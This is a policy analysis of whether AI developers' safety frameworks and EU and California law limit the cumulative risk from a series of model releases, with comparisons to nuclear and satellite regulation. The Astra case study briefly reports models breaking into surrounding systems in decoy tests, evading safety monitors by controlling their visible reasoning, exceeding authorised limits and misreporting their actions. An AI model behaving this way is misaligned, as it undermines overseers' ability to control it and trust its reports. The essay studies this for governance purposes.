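AI developers' release rules and the law mostly don't count risk from earlier releases. OpenAI and Meta compare new models with earlier ones and reuse what they learned about safeguards, but neither they nor Google DeepMind has published a limit on the total risk from a series of models. The rules in Europe and California don't require such a limit. Anthropic is a partial exception because its periodic Risk Reports assess all its deployed models together.

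Some rules would catch a gradual build-up of risk and others would miss it. Suppose a company makes ten small updates to a model, each of which raises its score on a dangerous task by 3 points, and staff investigate any rise of 10 points or more. They will never investigate if they compare each update with the version just before it, but they will investigate at the fourth update if they compare it with the last version they fully assessed.

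### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judges one deployment at a time. A deployment can be a new model or a new way of offering an old one, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. The framework applies if the deployment might reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report covers the resulting risk.

Read literally, this wording could exempt the tenth model to reach High if an earlier report already covered the same danger. But OpenAI's examples of what the framework covers include every frontier model it plans to release, so staff should at least test the tenth model.

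OpenAI's framework covers small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI makes a new version by adjusting or compressing a model that fell below the High capability threshold, it ordinarily adds no safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. The framework doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with when OpenAI updates a model that it has already updated.

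The thresholds provide some protection against gradual drift. OpenAI compares how much a model helps with biological weapons to the tools of 2021, and how much it speeds up AI research to its researchers' work in 2024. Those baselines don't change as OpenAI releases more models, so many small updates should eventually cross a threshold if staff keep running the tests.

OpenAI also often reuses safeguards from earlier models. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for the two models before it, so one flaw could affect all three.

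OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet its legal obligations. Under the framework, staff assess each covered model before deployment and document why its risks are acceptable. They must also record foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A later release could be one, for example if attackers could combine the two models.

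After deployment, OpenAI updates a model's report if it has good reason to think that something, such as further training, a serious incident or a new use, has seriously undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. When it releases an updated version, it may run a few quick tests to see whether that version needs a fuller review.

Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. This is the closest either framework comes to a regular review, but OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under European rules.

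These exceptions are reasonable for a review of one model, but less so for a series of models. A model can become more dangerous while its capabilities stay the same, because more people use it or because other models make it more useful to an attacker. The duty to respond to serious changes might lead developers to address this, but only if somebody notices. The second exception also allows an old model's report to go out of date just as a new model comes onto the market alongside it.

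OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So its staff may already have some of the figures needed for a rough total, but the framework doesn't require them to calculate one.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta has a better rule for updates. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, requires a public "preparedness report" when the company releases a frontier model trained from scratch, or a significant update that used substantially more computing power than "the last model version with a published preparedness report".

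Small increases therefore add up. If each of four updates raises the total computing power by 10%, the fourth version has used 46% more than the last one Meta reported on. Meta doesn't define "substantial", but a 46% increase would be harder to dismiss than four separate increases of 10%.

The rule about capabilities is weaker. Meta must publish a report if changes to a released model "materially increase capabilities" in dangerous areas, but it doesn't specify which version to measure the increase from. It presumes that smaller modifications leave the model's risk rating unchanged, even if they increase those capabilities, and it sets no limit on how many it may make before checking the rating again.

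Meta's staff consider a range of ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and give the model one overall risk rating: critical, high, or "moderate or lower". If the rating is high, Meta may release the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Several models could each pass this test, but Meta has no rating for their combined risk.

Meta also promises to regularly assess the risk from its internal use of frontier models and to send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. That review could cover several models at once, but it wouldn't include the risk from the models Meta has released.

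Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised the company for not defining those terms or setting criteria for how much risk from misaligned models it would accept. Unless a company decides how much risk to accept from each model, it can't work out how much it is accepting from several models together.

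Google DeepMind made stronger commitments than the other developers to track changes outside the model under review, including its own progress in using AI to speed up research. Such tracking could help a little in counting risk from earlier releases, because a company that checks the state of the world before each release has some chance of noticing if earlier releases have made it more dangerous.

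### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to decide whether each kind of systemic risk from a model is acceptable, and whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. The overall risk covers all the kinds of systemic risk from that one model, but not the risk from the company's other models.

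The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it should allow for tests that miss a dangerous ability, safeguards that fail, and models that become more capable after the assessment. A generous margin could cover some of the gradual change from small updates, but not the combined risk of an unlimited number of releases, because each new model gets its own margin.

The "similarly safe or safer" exception that OpenAI uses comes from the Code. A developer compares a new model with an earlier one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would make it more dangerous. As long as the earlier model stays the same, a developer can't use the exception to release a series of models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last. But ten new models that are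 each exactly as dangerous as the earlier one would all qualify.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. So California mostly holds companies to rules they wrote themselves, and a company whose framework says it will judge each model alone can comply without counting risk from its earlier releases.

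The one recurring requirement in the California law is that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Here too, only the reports on individual models cover risk from public use.

| Rules | What triggers a review or report | What happens with small updates | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
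| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A deployment that might reach a threshold | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Fixed thresholds; for updates, unspecified |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Deployment, a serious change in risk, or the six-monthly check | Quick tests are possible | The last report, or an earlier model already found acceptable |
| Meta's framework | A new model or a significant update | The model normally keeps its risk rating | For computing power, the last version with a report; for capabilities, unspecified |
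| EU Code of Practice | Release, or a serious change in risk | Quick tests at suitable points | The last report, or an earlier model already found acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | No new report unless the change is substantial | The existing model |

### Harm from a single incident

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, "arising from a single incident". OpenAI's definition of systemic risk uses nearly the same words. The law's thresholds are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the legal definition is stricter in that respect.

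But it leaves out damage spread over many incidents. If criminals used a model in 1,000 attacks that each cost $5 million, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come close to the limit. OpenAI's definition could cover some harm of this kind. It also lists harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which rarely happens in one incident.

OpenAI and Meta focus their main frameworks on harms that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that gradual harms can be serious, but deals with them under other policies. The main frameworks would therefore exclude much of the slow weakening of society that worries Kasirzadeh.

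Under the single-incident wording, the chances of a catastrophe can still be combined across models. If twenty models each had an independent 1% chance of contributing to an attack that killed 100 people, the law's definition would cover every one of those attacks, and the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The law leaves that total uncounted because it doesn't require developers to calculate it, and changing the definition of a catastrophe wouldn't add that requirement.

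A practical reason to define harm by incident is that investigators can sometimes trace an attack to one model. It's much harder to tell which company's model caused a general rise in fraud. To count gradual harm, a regulator would need either a way to divide the blame among companies or a limit for the whole industry.

### What outside assessments found

Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that developers' criteria for accepting the combination of different risks from one system were often absent or implicit. This isn't direct evidence about a series of releases, but a company that has no method for combining one model's risks is unlikely to have one for combining risks across many models.

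Other industries have methods for this. Some add up the separate risks, giving more weight to the worst. Another allows one risk to increase if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues think it is unclear how well these methods would work for AI. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise safe.

Adding up the same risk across releases should be easier, in one way, than adding up different kinds of risk. Combining the risk of a cyberattack with the risk of discrimination requires deciding how many cases of one are as bad as one case of the other. Someone adding up the chances that each of two models causes a deadly pandemic can skip that step, although they still need to know how the two chances are related.

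The Code of Practice allows developers to express a risk in several ways, including as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". A regulator could at least roughly add up risks given as ranges, but a developer that doesn't want to know its total can use words instead.

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%.

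None of the twelve companies stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or described a process for deciding how much to tolerate. Ten did little or nothing to track changes in risk from outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

These low scores don't prove that the companies are careless, because the researchers judged written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also scored Meta's earlier framework, not its current one. But if a company calculates total risk privately, outsiders can't hold it to the result.

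The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. They worried that this could lead all the companies to lower their standards together.

### How marginal risk can hide a growing total

Marginal risk seems a natural thing for a company to measure, but it can make a large increase look like many small ones.

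Suppose each new model may raise the existing risk by up to 5%. The second model's 5% applies to a level the first has already raised, so the increases compound. After n releases, the risk could be up to 1.05^n times its starting level.

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

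Twenty releases multiply the risk by 2.65, although each one met the 5% limit. If the company had measured each model against the original level, it would have stopped at the second.

A company can get a dangerous model past this limit, as with other per-release limits, by releasing it in stages. It couldn't release a model that raised the risk by 20%, but it could release four successive versions that each raised it by about 4.7%. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, since frequent small releases are normal in software development.

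The problem gets worse with more companies. If five companies each make twenty releases, and each compares its models with whatever is available at the time, there could be 100 increases of 5%, which together would multiply the risk by about 130. Real increases wouldn't be so regular, and better defences might lower the risk between releases, but the rule itself doesn't limit the total increase.

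Total risk can be large even when the marginal risk of each release is zero. Suppose the available models pose a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and every new model replaces an equally dangerous one. No release adds risk, yet the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is nearly 10%.

Ziosi and colleagues discuss the danger of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. One reason is that companies use different baselines. Some compare a model with what people can do unaided, some with the world at an earlier date, and others with their own previous model or their competitors' models, so two companies could report the same marginal risk and mean very different things.

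Some relative standards don't let risk drift upwards. One used in European transport rules requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so it permits no increases that could compound. The total risk can still be large, as in the example with a steady 1% a year.

### Where the rules allow it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause on marginal risk. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

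The last of these restrictions stops OpenAI from setting lower standards than the least careful company, so two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering each other's standards. But everyone else's standards could still fall towards those of the least careful company. And if OpenAI used the clause several times, it could find each time that the increase in risk wasn't meaningful.

Even without that clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, but the framework has no instruction to consider the remaining risk from OpenAI's own earlier releases.

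Meta mostly measures a model's risk against a world without advanced AI, so its baseline doesn't rise with each new model. For example, it considers whether a model would make a major cyberattack much cheaper than it would be without frontier AI. But one route to its critical rating requires that a model could "uniquely enable" such an attack. If a competitor's model could already enable it, Meta might argue that its own wasn't unique. Meta would still have to treat its model as high risk and add safeguards if the model could contribute substantially to such an attack.

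The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a baseline that could shift over time. Its lowest tier for cyberattacks covers models that give help equivalent to "publicly available resources". Once companies publish the weights of capable models, those models are publicly available resources too, so the tier could include more dangerous models every year.

### The case for marginal risk

Measuring marginal risk is often the right way to decide whether a release will do harm, because a company doesn't cause harm that would have happened anyway. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, refusing to release another one denies people its benefits without protecting anyone.

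If a company discounts a new model's benefits because they overlap with those of older models, it would be inconsistent not to discount the risks too.

OpenAI's other reason for its clause is that strong safeguards on one company's model do less good if attackers can use a competitor's. Keeping those safeguards may then burden honest users for little gain in safety.

### The case against it

Critics compare this to a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. People wouldn't usually excuse it for endangering everyone's lives just because a second laboratory was equally careless.

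The comparison works well for accidents, but it doesn't quite show that marginal risk is the wrong measure, because one laboratory barely changes how much risk another adds. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of starting a pandemic, the tenth still raises the total risk by 0.91 percentage points. Its marginal risk, calculated accurately, is almost as strong a reason to reject it as if it were the only laboratory.

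The discount is large only when the dangers overlap, as when several models would give an attacker the same instructions for a weapon. But one company's unsafe model doesn't make another company's model any less likely to escape its developer's control or attack a system on its own initiative.

OpenAI's clause applies to a whole category of capability, such as cybersecurity, and doesn't separate these two cases. It would be more convincing if it allowed the company to relax only its safeguards against malicious users, because a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason for a company to monitor its own models less closely.

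Overlap also means that a company's own figures can't show how much risk the companies could remove by acting together. Suppose each of ten companies has an independent 50% chance of causing the same irreversible catastrophe. The first raises the total risk by 50 percentage points, but the tenth raises it by only 0.1, because a catastrophe is nearly certain by then. Each company can truthfully say that the world would be almost as dangerous if it alone stopped. Stopping together would make the world much safer, but each company's marginal figure leaves this out because it is calculated as if the others will continue.

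Counting only one company's share of the risk may not reduce it enough to matter, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If ten companies evenly shared a 10% chance of causing extinction, each would account for 1%, which is still far more than most people would let a company impose on them.

It is probably best to report both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk helps a company judge whether one more release will make things worse. Absolute risk, measured the same way every time, shows how bad things have become. A company that reports only marginal risk can't notice when small increases add up to a level of risk it would never have accepted in one step.

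### OpenAI's Astra releases

OpenAI's 2026 decisions about its Astra models are a good test of how these rules work in practice, because the company gave unusually detailed reasons and in one case held a model back.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. By August 18, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring was adding about 20% to its computing costs.

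On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. In tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI judged Astra against a fixed threshold that depends only on what a model can do, so earlier releases didn't affect the result.

When OpenAI decided to release Astra, it concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Much of its evidence was a comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Another evaluation used decoys to check whether a model would break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

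Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. But Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try.

These results are mostly encouraging, but they are rates, and total risk also depends on how much people use a model. Astra let through 8.5% of the trick requests and Sol 41%, nearly five times as many. If attackers made five times as many attempts on Astra, it would give dangerous help about as many times as Sol did, and that help would come from a more capable model. Other safeguards should catch some of these requests. Similarly, if customers gave Astra more than twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the total number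 of serious flags could rise.

OpenAI did consider its earlier models in other ways. It checked that Astra could resist tricks that had worked in previous rounds of testing, and noted it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. It also said it took the trend in evading monitors seriously. But it did not publish an estimate of how much risk the series had created.

On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation for "dots", a new product made up of AI agents that run all the time. The agents used Astra, so a count of models would miss this new way for the same model to cause harm. An appendix may be an adequate place to assess the extra risk, but a company that limited its total risk would also need to subtract that risk from the amount it was still willing to accept.

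The day before, OpenAI had announced that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised limits and one of whether it reported its actions properly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

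In this decision, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of the model's own faults, which is evidence that judging models one at a time doesn't always lead to laxity. The decision also shows that comparing a model with the previous release can make a company stricter. If no model may behave worse than the last, standards can't slip by 5% at a time, at least on the qualities the company tests.

But the reasons again concerned only one model. OpenAI didn't say that it had already accepted enough risk from GPT-6 Astra and the products built on it, or that two Critical models in two months would be too many. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done slightly better than its predecessor on both tests, none of the stated reasons would have counted against it.

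OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal use and public release. Those stages cover the life of one model. To judge the series, a committee would also need to know whether GPT-6 Astra would stay in use alongside the new model, and how many more Critical models the company expected to release in the next year.

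In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If the total risk from all companies' releases matters, there is another reason to agree. OpenAI can limit only its own releases, and its committee treats other companies' models as part of the background. Only a government, or an agreement between the companies, could set a limit that covered them all.

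## How do nuclear and space regulators treat risks that add up?

American nuclear regulators become stricter about new risks as a reactor's existing risk rises, and they ask its owner to keep track of earlier changes. Regulators of rockets and satellites mostly judge each object alone, and the growth of huge satellite fleets has shown that this can miss risks that add up across a fleet. Neither group limits the total risk from its industry.

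### Changes to a nuclear plant

Nuclear plant owners often want to change how their plants run, for example by testing some valves less frequently. Each change may make an accident slightly more likely, and a plant can accumulate many changes over decades.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes one way to judge such requests in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174. The owner first estimates the change's effect with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often different combinations of failures would cause an accident. The model's two main outputs are core damage frequency, which is how often the reactor's core would suffer severe damage, and large early release frequency, which is how often a lot of radioactive material would escape before emergency measures could protect people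 nearby.

The NRC then compares the increases with the limits below, which are easiest to read as accidents per million years of running one reactor.

| Increase in core damage | Increase in large early releases | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers it even if the owner hasn't calculated the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases |
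| Above 10 | Above 1 | Doesn't normally consider it |

A change that clearly lowers both figures passes this test however dangerous the plant already is.

Whether a change is allowed therefore depends partly on the plant's existing total. A change that adds 5 could go ahead at a plant with a total of 40, but not normally at one with a total of 120. Each increase also leaves less room for later ones. A plant with a total of 70 has room for about six changes that add 5 each. If the only rule were a limit of 10 per change, its owner could keep making such changes indefinitely.

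Besides meeting the numerical limits, a change must preserve the plant's safety margins and its separate layers of protection, and the owner must monitor the results. The NRC treats the limits as approximate and examines requests more closely as they approach those limits. Owners may use a different method if they can justify it.

The NRC could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk as long as each plant remained adequately safe. It chose to allow only small ones because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

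### Keeping track of earlier changes

Limits that depend on a plant's total risk work only if somebody keeps the total up to date. Ideally, the owner's risk model already includes every earlier change. For each approved or pending change missing from the model, the NRC asks the owner to report the estimated increase in risk, the equipment and procedures affected, any qualitative arguments, and any compensating measures the owner promised. The NRC also wants to see that owners use risk assessment to make plants safer, not just to "systematically increase risk".

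A nuclear plant owner can put several changes into one request, but must then assess them both individually and together. The NRC doesn't want owners to offset an increase in risk from common problems with a decrease in risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

The NRC also looks for common causes of failure. If an owner relaxes the testing of all valves of one type, the valves could deteriorate unnoticed and fail together. When the effects of a broad change are uncertain, the NRC expects the owner to introduce it gradually.

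The rules are weakest for the smallest changes, since the owner doesn't have to calculate the plant's total for an increase below 1. A hundred changes that each added 0.9 would add 90. Tracking should reveal this, and if there are signs that a plant's total is well above 100, the NRC wants the owner to focus on lowering it. But the exemption has much the same weakness that Lundgren and Stefánsson found in ignoring small risks. An earlier draft, which the NRC (1997) described in a policy paper, was stricter. It required the increases to be small in total, and it let a plant above the limit propose only changes that added no risk.

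In July 2026, the NRC proposed closing this gap for owners who want to approve their own changes. Owners can already make minor changes without permission, and the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them use risk calculations to show that a change is minor. Each change would have to add less than 0.5 to core damage and 0.05 to large early releases, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC. The plant's total would also have to stay below 100 for core damage and 10 for large early releases, so owners could no longer skip calculating it.

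The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal overall, but noted that deciding whether a change preserves safety margins and layers of protection takes a lot of judgement, which NRC staff currently check. It recommended that the first audits of self-approved changes focus on that judgement. AI developers also approve their own releases, mostly without a cap on total risk.

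### What the nuclear limits leave out

All of these limits apply to one reactor for one year. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 100 per million years. It would average one core damage accident per century, with a 33% chance of at least one in 40 years. With 200 such reactors, the chance is 55%. For large early releases, where the limit is ten times stricter, the chances are about 4% and 8%. Real reactors may be much safer than the limit, but the guide doesn't cap the national total, which can rise as companies build more of them.

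This is partly because the NRC's safety goals concern the risk to individuals. Under these goals, nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. The NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for a person's risk of fatal cancer, and large early releases for the risk of dying soon after an accident. A new plant a thousand miles away hardly affects either risk, so a limit on each plant protects the people living near it reasonably well.

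Like Aboodi and colleagues' argument about the two skiers, this reasoning applies less well to AI models, because they could all endanger the same people. Even for reactors, it offers little to someone who wants the country to avoid any major accident.

### Launches and falling satellites

American rules limit the expected number of public casualties from a commercial rocket launch to 1 in 10,000. The company adds up the small risks to everyone who might be in danger. If a million people each had a 1 in 10 billion chance of injury, the launch would just meet the limit. The limit applies to each launch separately, so the rule doesn't count the total risk from many launches.

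A similar guideline applies to objects that fall back to Earth. In 2001, the US government decided that the risk of a casualty from a large re-entering object should be no more than 1 in 10,000, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's 2023 report to Congress, *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations*.

That seemed tiny when few objects came down, but companies now launch satellites in constellations of thousands. *Large Constellations of Satellites* (2022), a study by the GAO, a congressional watchdog, counted almost 5,500 active satellites in spring 2022 and cited an estimate that companies would launch another 58,000 by 2030. The table below assumes that every object just meets the limit, that the risks are independent, and that no object injures more than one person.

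| Objects that re-enter | Expected casualties | Chance of at least one casualty | Limit per object needed to keep the total at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 58,000 | 5.8 | 99.7% | 1 in 580 million |

The risk also continues for as long as companies replace their satellites. If a company with a constellation of 10,000 satellites replaces each one every five years, 2,000 will come down each year. If each reentry carries the maximum risk allowed, that means one casualty every five years on average.

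Which objects regulators count also matters. A stack of 60 first-generation satellites from Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, weighs just over 17 tons. A limit that covered only the satellites would leave out the upper stage of the rocket that carries them, which weighs over 25 tons and may later fall to Earth as well.

### The dispute over Starlink

In its 2023 report, the FAA projected the risk from 12 large constellations that companies had proposed by March 2021. If the companies built all of them and debris from Starlink satellites survived re-entry, about 28,000 dangerous fragments would reach the ground each year by 2035. They would injure or kill an average of 0.6 people a year. That equals the risk from 6,000 objects that each just met the 1 in 10,000 limit. The chance of debris bringing down an aircraft would be 0.0007 a year.

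The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the satellites, assessed this risk one spacecraft at a time. The FAA pointed out that this "does not account for cumulative risk".

Starlink accounted for more than 85% of the projected risk. SpaceX had told regulators that its satellites burn up completely, and the FAA acknowledged that if so, the overall risk would barely rise. AccuWeather reported that the FCC had accepted SpaceX's assessment. SpaceX rejected the FAA's projection, arguing that it relied on an old study of different satellites.

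The Aerospace Corporation, the research group that produced the estimates, said it was reviewing its data with SpaceX and others. But it warned that with thousands of satellites coming down, "even a small amount of debris can impose a significant risk over time" (quoted in Geo News, 2023).

A safe record couldn't settle the dispute. SpaceNews cited astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's count of 358 Starlink satellites that had already come down. Even if each had carried a full 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance that none of them hurt anyone would have been 96%. Direct evidence on whether debris survives would be much more informative, and the FAA recommended collecting it.

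Other estimates are uncertain too. Aerospace Corporation's *Large Constellation Disposal Hazards* put the risk to people on the ground at no more than one casualty every ten years, a sixth of the figure the FAA reported. It also noted that there was little hard data on how much debris survives reentry.

SpaceX and the FAA disagreed about the risk from each satellite, not about whether the risks add up. Whether that risk is zero or 1 in 10,000 hardly matters for one satellite, but across thousands the difference could be a casualty every couple of years. Because the satellites share a design, an error in estimating the risk from one is likely to apply to all of them, as with AI models that share a safeguard.

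When the FAA reported to Congress, neither agency limited the casualty risk from a constellation as a whole. The FAA thought it could review this combined risk if it changed its regulations, but wouldn't if the FCC or the Department of Commerce began regulating the problem. The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from abroad, so if a company launched half its constellation outside the FAA's authority, the FAA might count only the other half.

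Regulators may already have most of the figures they need to add up the total risk. According to *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations*, the technical report behind the FAA's projection, the FCC's newer rules require companies to quantify the casualty risk from their satellites. Someone would still have to be responsible for adding up those figures and deciding what total is too high.

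A cap on falling debris could also backfire if companies met it by leaving dead satellites in orbit, where they can collide with others. The FAA cited 210 warnings in one week of 2014 that two objects would pass within 5 km of each other. By August 2021, there were about 60,000 such close passes a week. Removing a dead satellite replaces a lasting collision risk in orbit with a brief risk on the ground, so regulators would have to weigh both to set a sensible cap.

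### Rates and growing traffic

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is a rate, so it doesn't limit the total number of failures. Suppose every aircraft has 100 critical systems and each just meets the limit. At 50 million flight-hours a year, the expected number of catastrophic failures is five a year. If traffic doubles, it rises to ten, even though each aircraft is as safe as before.

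This is reasonable for passengers, because each person's risk depends mainly on how many hours they fly, and more flights carry more people who want to travel. It would be less reasonable for AI, because growing use can increase the danger even to people who never use it.

Aviation regulators derived their limit from a total risk for each aircraft, not for the whole industry. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, so they divided one in ten million by 100 to get a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure. The figure of 100 was arbitrary, but the method shows that regulators can set a sensible limit for each source of risk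 without knowing exactly how many sources there will be.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The numerical limits don't transfer well to AI. The NRC notes that existing reactors have decades of operating data, while advanced designs often lack extensive experimental data when their developers first apply for a licence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards says it is not obvious that safety requirements based on the weaknesses of older reactors are sufficient for new designs. A frontier AI model is more like one of these new reactors, but its developer may replace it within months, and would probably do so before anyone had collected enough data to estimate its failure rate.

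People also search for ways around an AI model's safeguards. A valve's failure rate may change as it ages, but it doesn't face attackers who share techniques online. A safeguard that worked well in last month's tests could become nearly useless after one person publishes a new trick.

The possible losses differ even more. If debris injured or killed 0.6 people a year worldwide, each person's annual risk would be about 1 in 13 billion. If that estimate were ten times too low, regulators could notice the casualties and tighten the rules. Nuclear accidents can do far more damage, but a country can still change its regulations afterward, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe. That makes it more important to limit the total risk from AI in advance, even though the total is much harder to estimate.

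However, it is easy to exaggerate how much more precise nuclear risk estimates are than AI ones. The NRC acknowledges that a plant's risk assessment omits some factors, such as how well the operating organisation performs, and that it may be impossible to tell how much risk is left out as a result. It still uses the estimates, but combines them with safety margins and several layers of protection, and allows only small increases in risk.

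An AI developer would benefit from tracking its earlier approvals even if it couldn't estimate probabilities. The NRC asks plant owners to record the arguments and compensating measures behind each change, and to have a procedure for revisiting decisions when an assumption proves wrong. Suppose eight of a developer's last ten approvals relied on the same monitoring system to catch misuse. Someone who read the safety reports separately might not notice how much depended on that system, but a single list of approvals and their safeguards would make it obvious. If an attacker found a way around the monitor, the company would know which approvals to reconsider.

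A developer could also apply stricter release standards as its existing risk rises, even if it can only estimate that risk in rough categories. For example, while a model with a serious known flaw remained in use, the developer could refuse any release that added to the same danger. It could still approve a release that reduced the danger, as the NRC does for a plant that is already over its limit. This would allow a safer replacement for an old model, which a fixed per-release threshold can block.

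Getting an honest baseline would be harder. Outside peers have reviewed nuclear plants' risk assessments for decades, and NRC staff can challenge an owner's figures. An AI developer estimating its own baseline would have a reason to keep it low, because a higher baseline would make its next release harder to approve.

The baseline also needs to be compared with a fixed limit. The NRC looks at both the increase in risk from each change and the plant's total risk, and the limit of 100 on the total stays the same however many changes the owner has made. An AI developer that measures only marginal risk has no figure for the total.

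## What would counting total risk look like at an AI developer, and has any done it?

To count total risk, an AI developer would add up the risk from all its models over a stated period and compare the sum with a limit that could stop the next release. No developer appears to have published a procedure that does all of this. Anthropic comes closest, having assessed its models together at regular intervals since February 2026 and published the findings, including some embarrassing ones. But it gives the results in words rather than numbers, and no result would automatically delay a release.

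### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report describes the company's risks as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

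A report must cover every model the public could use on that date. It must also cover an internal model if the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research without human direction is covered automatically.

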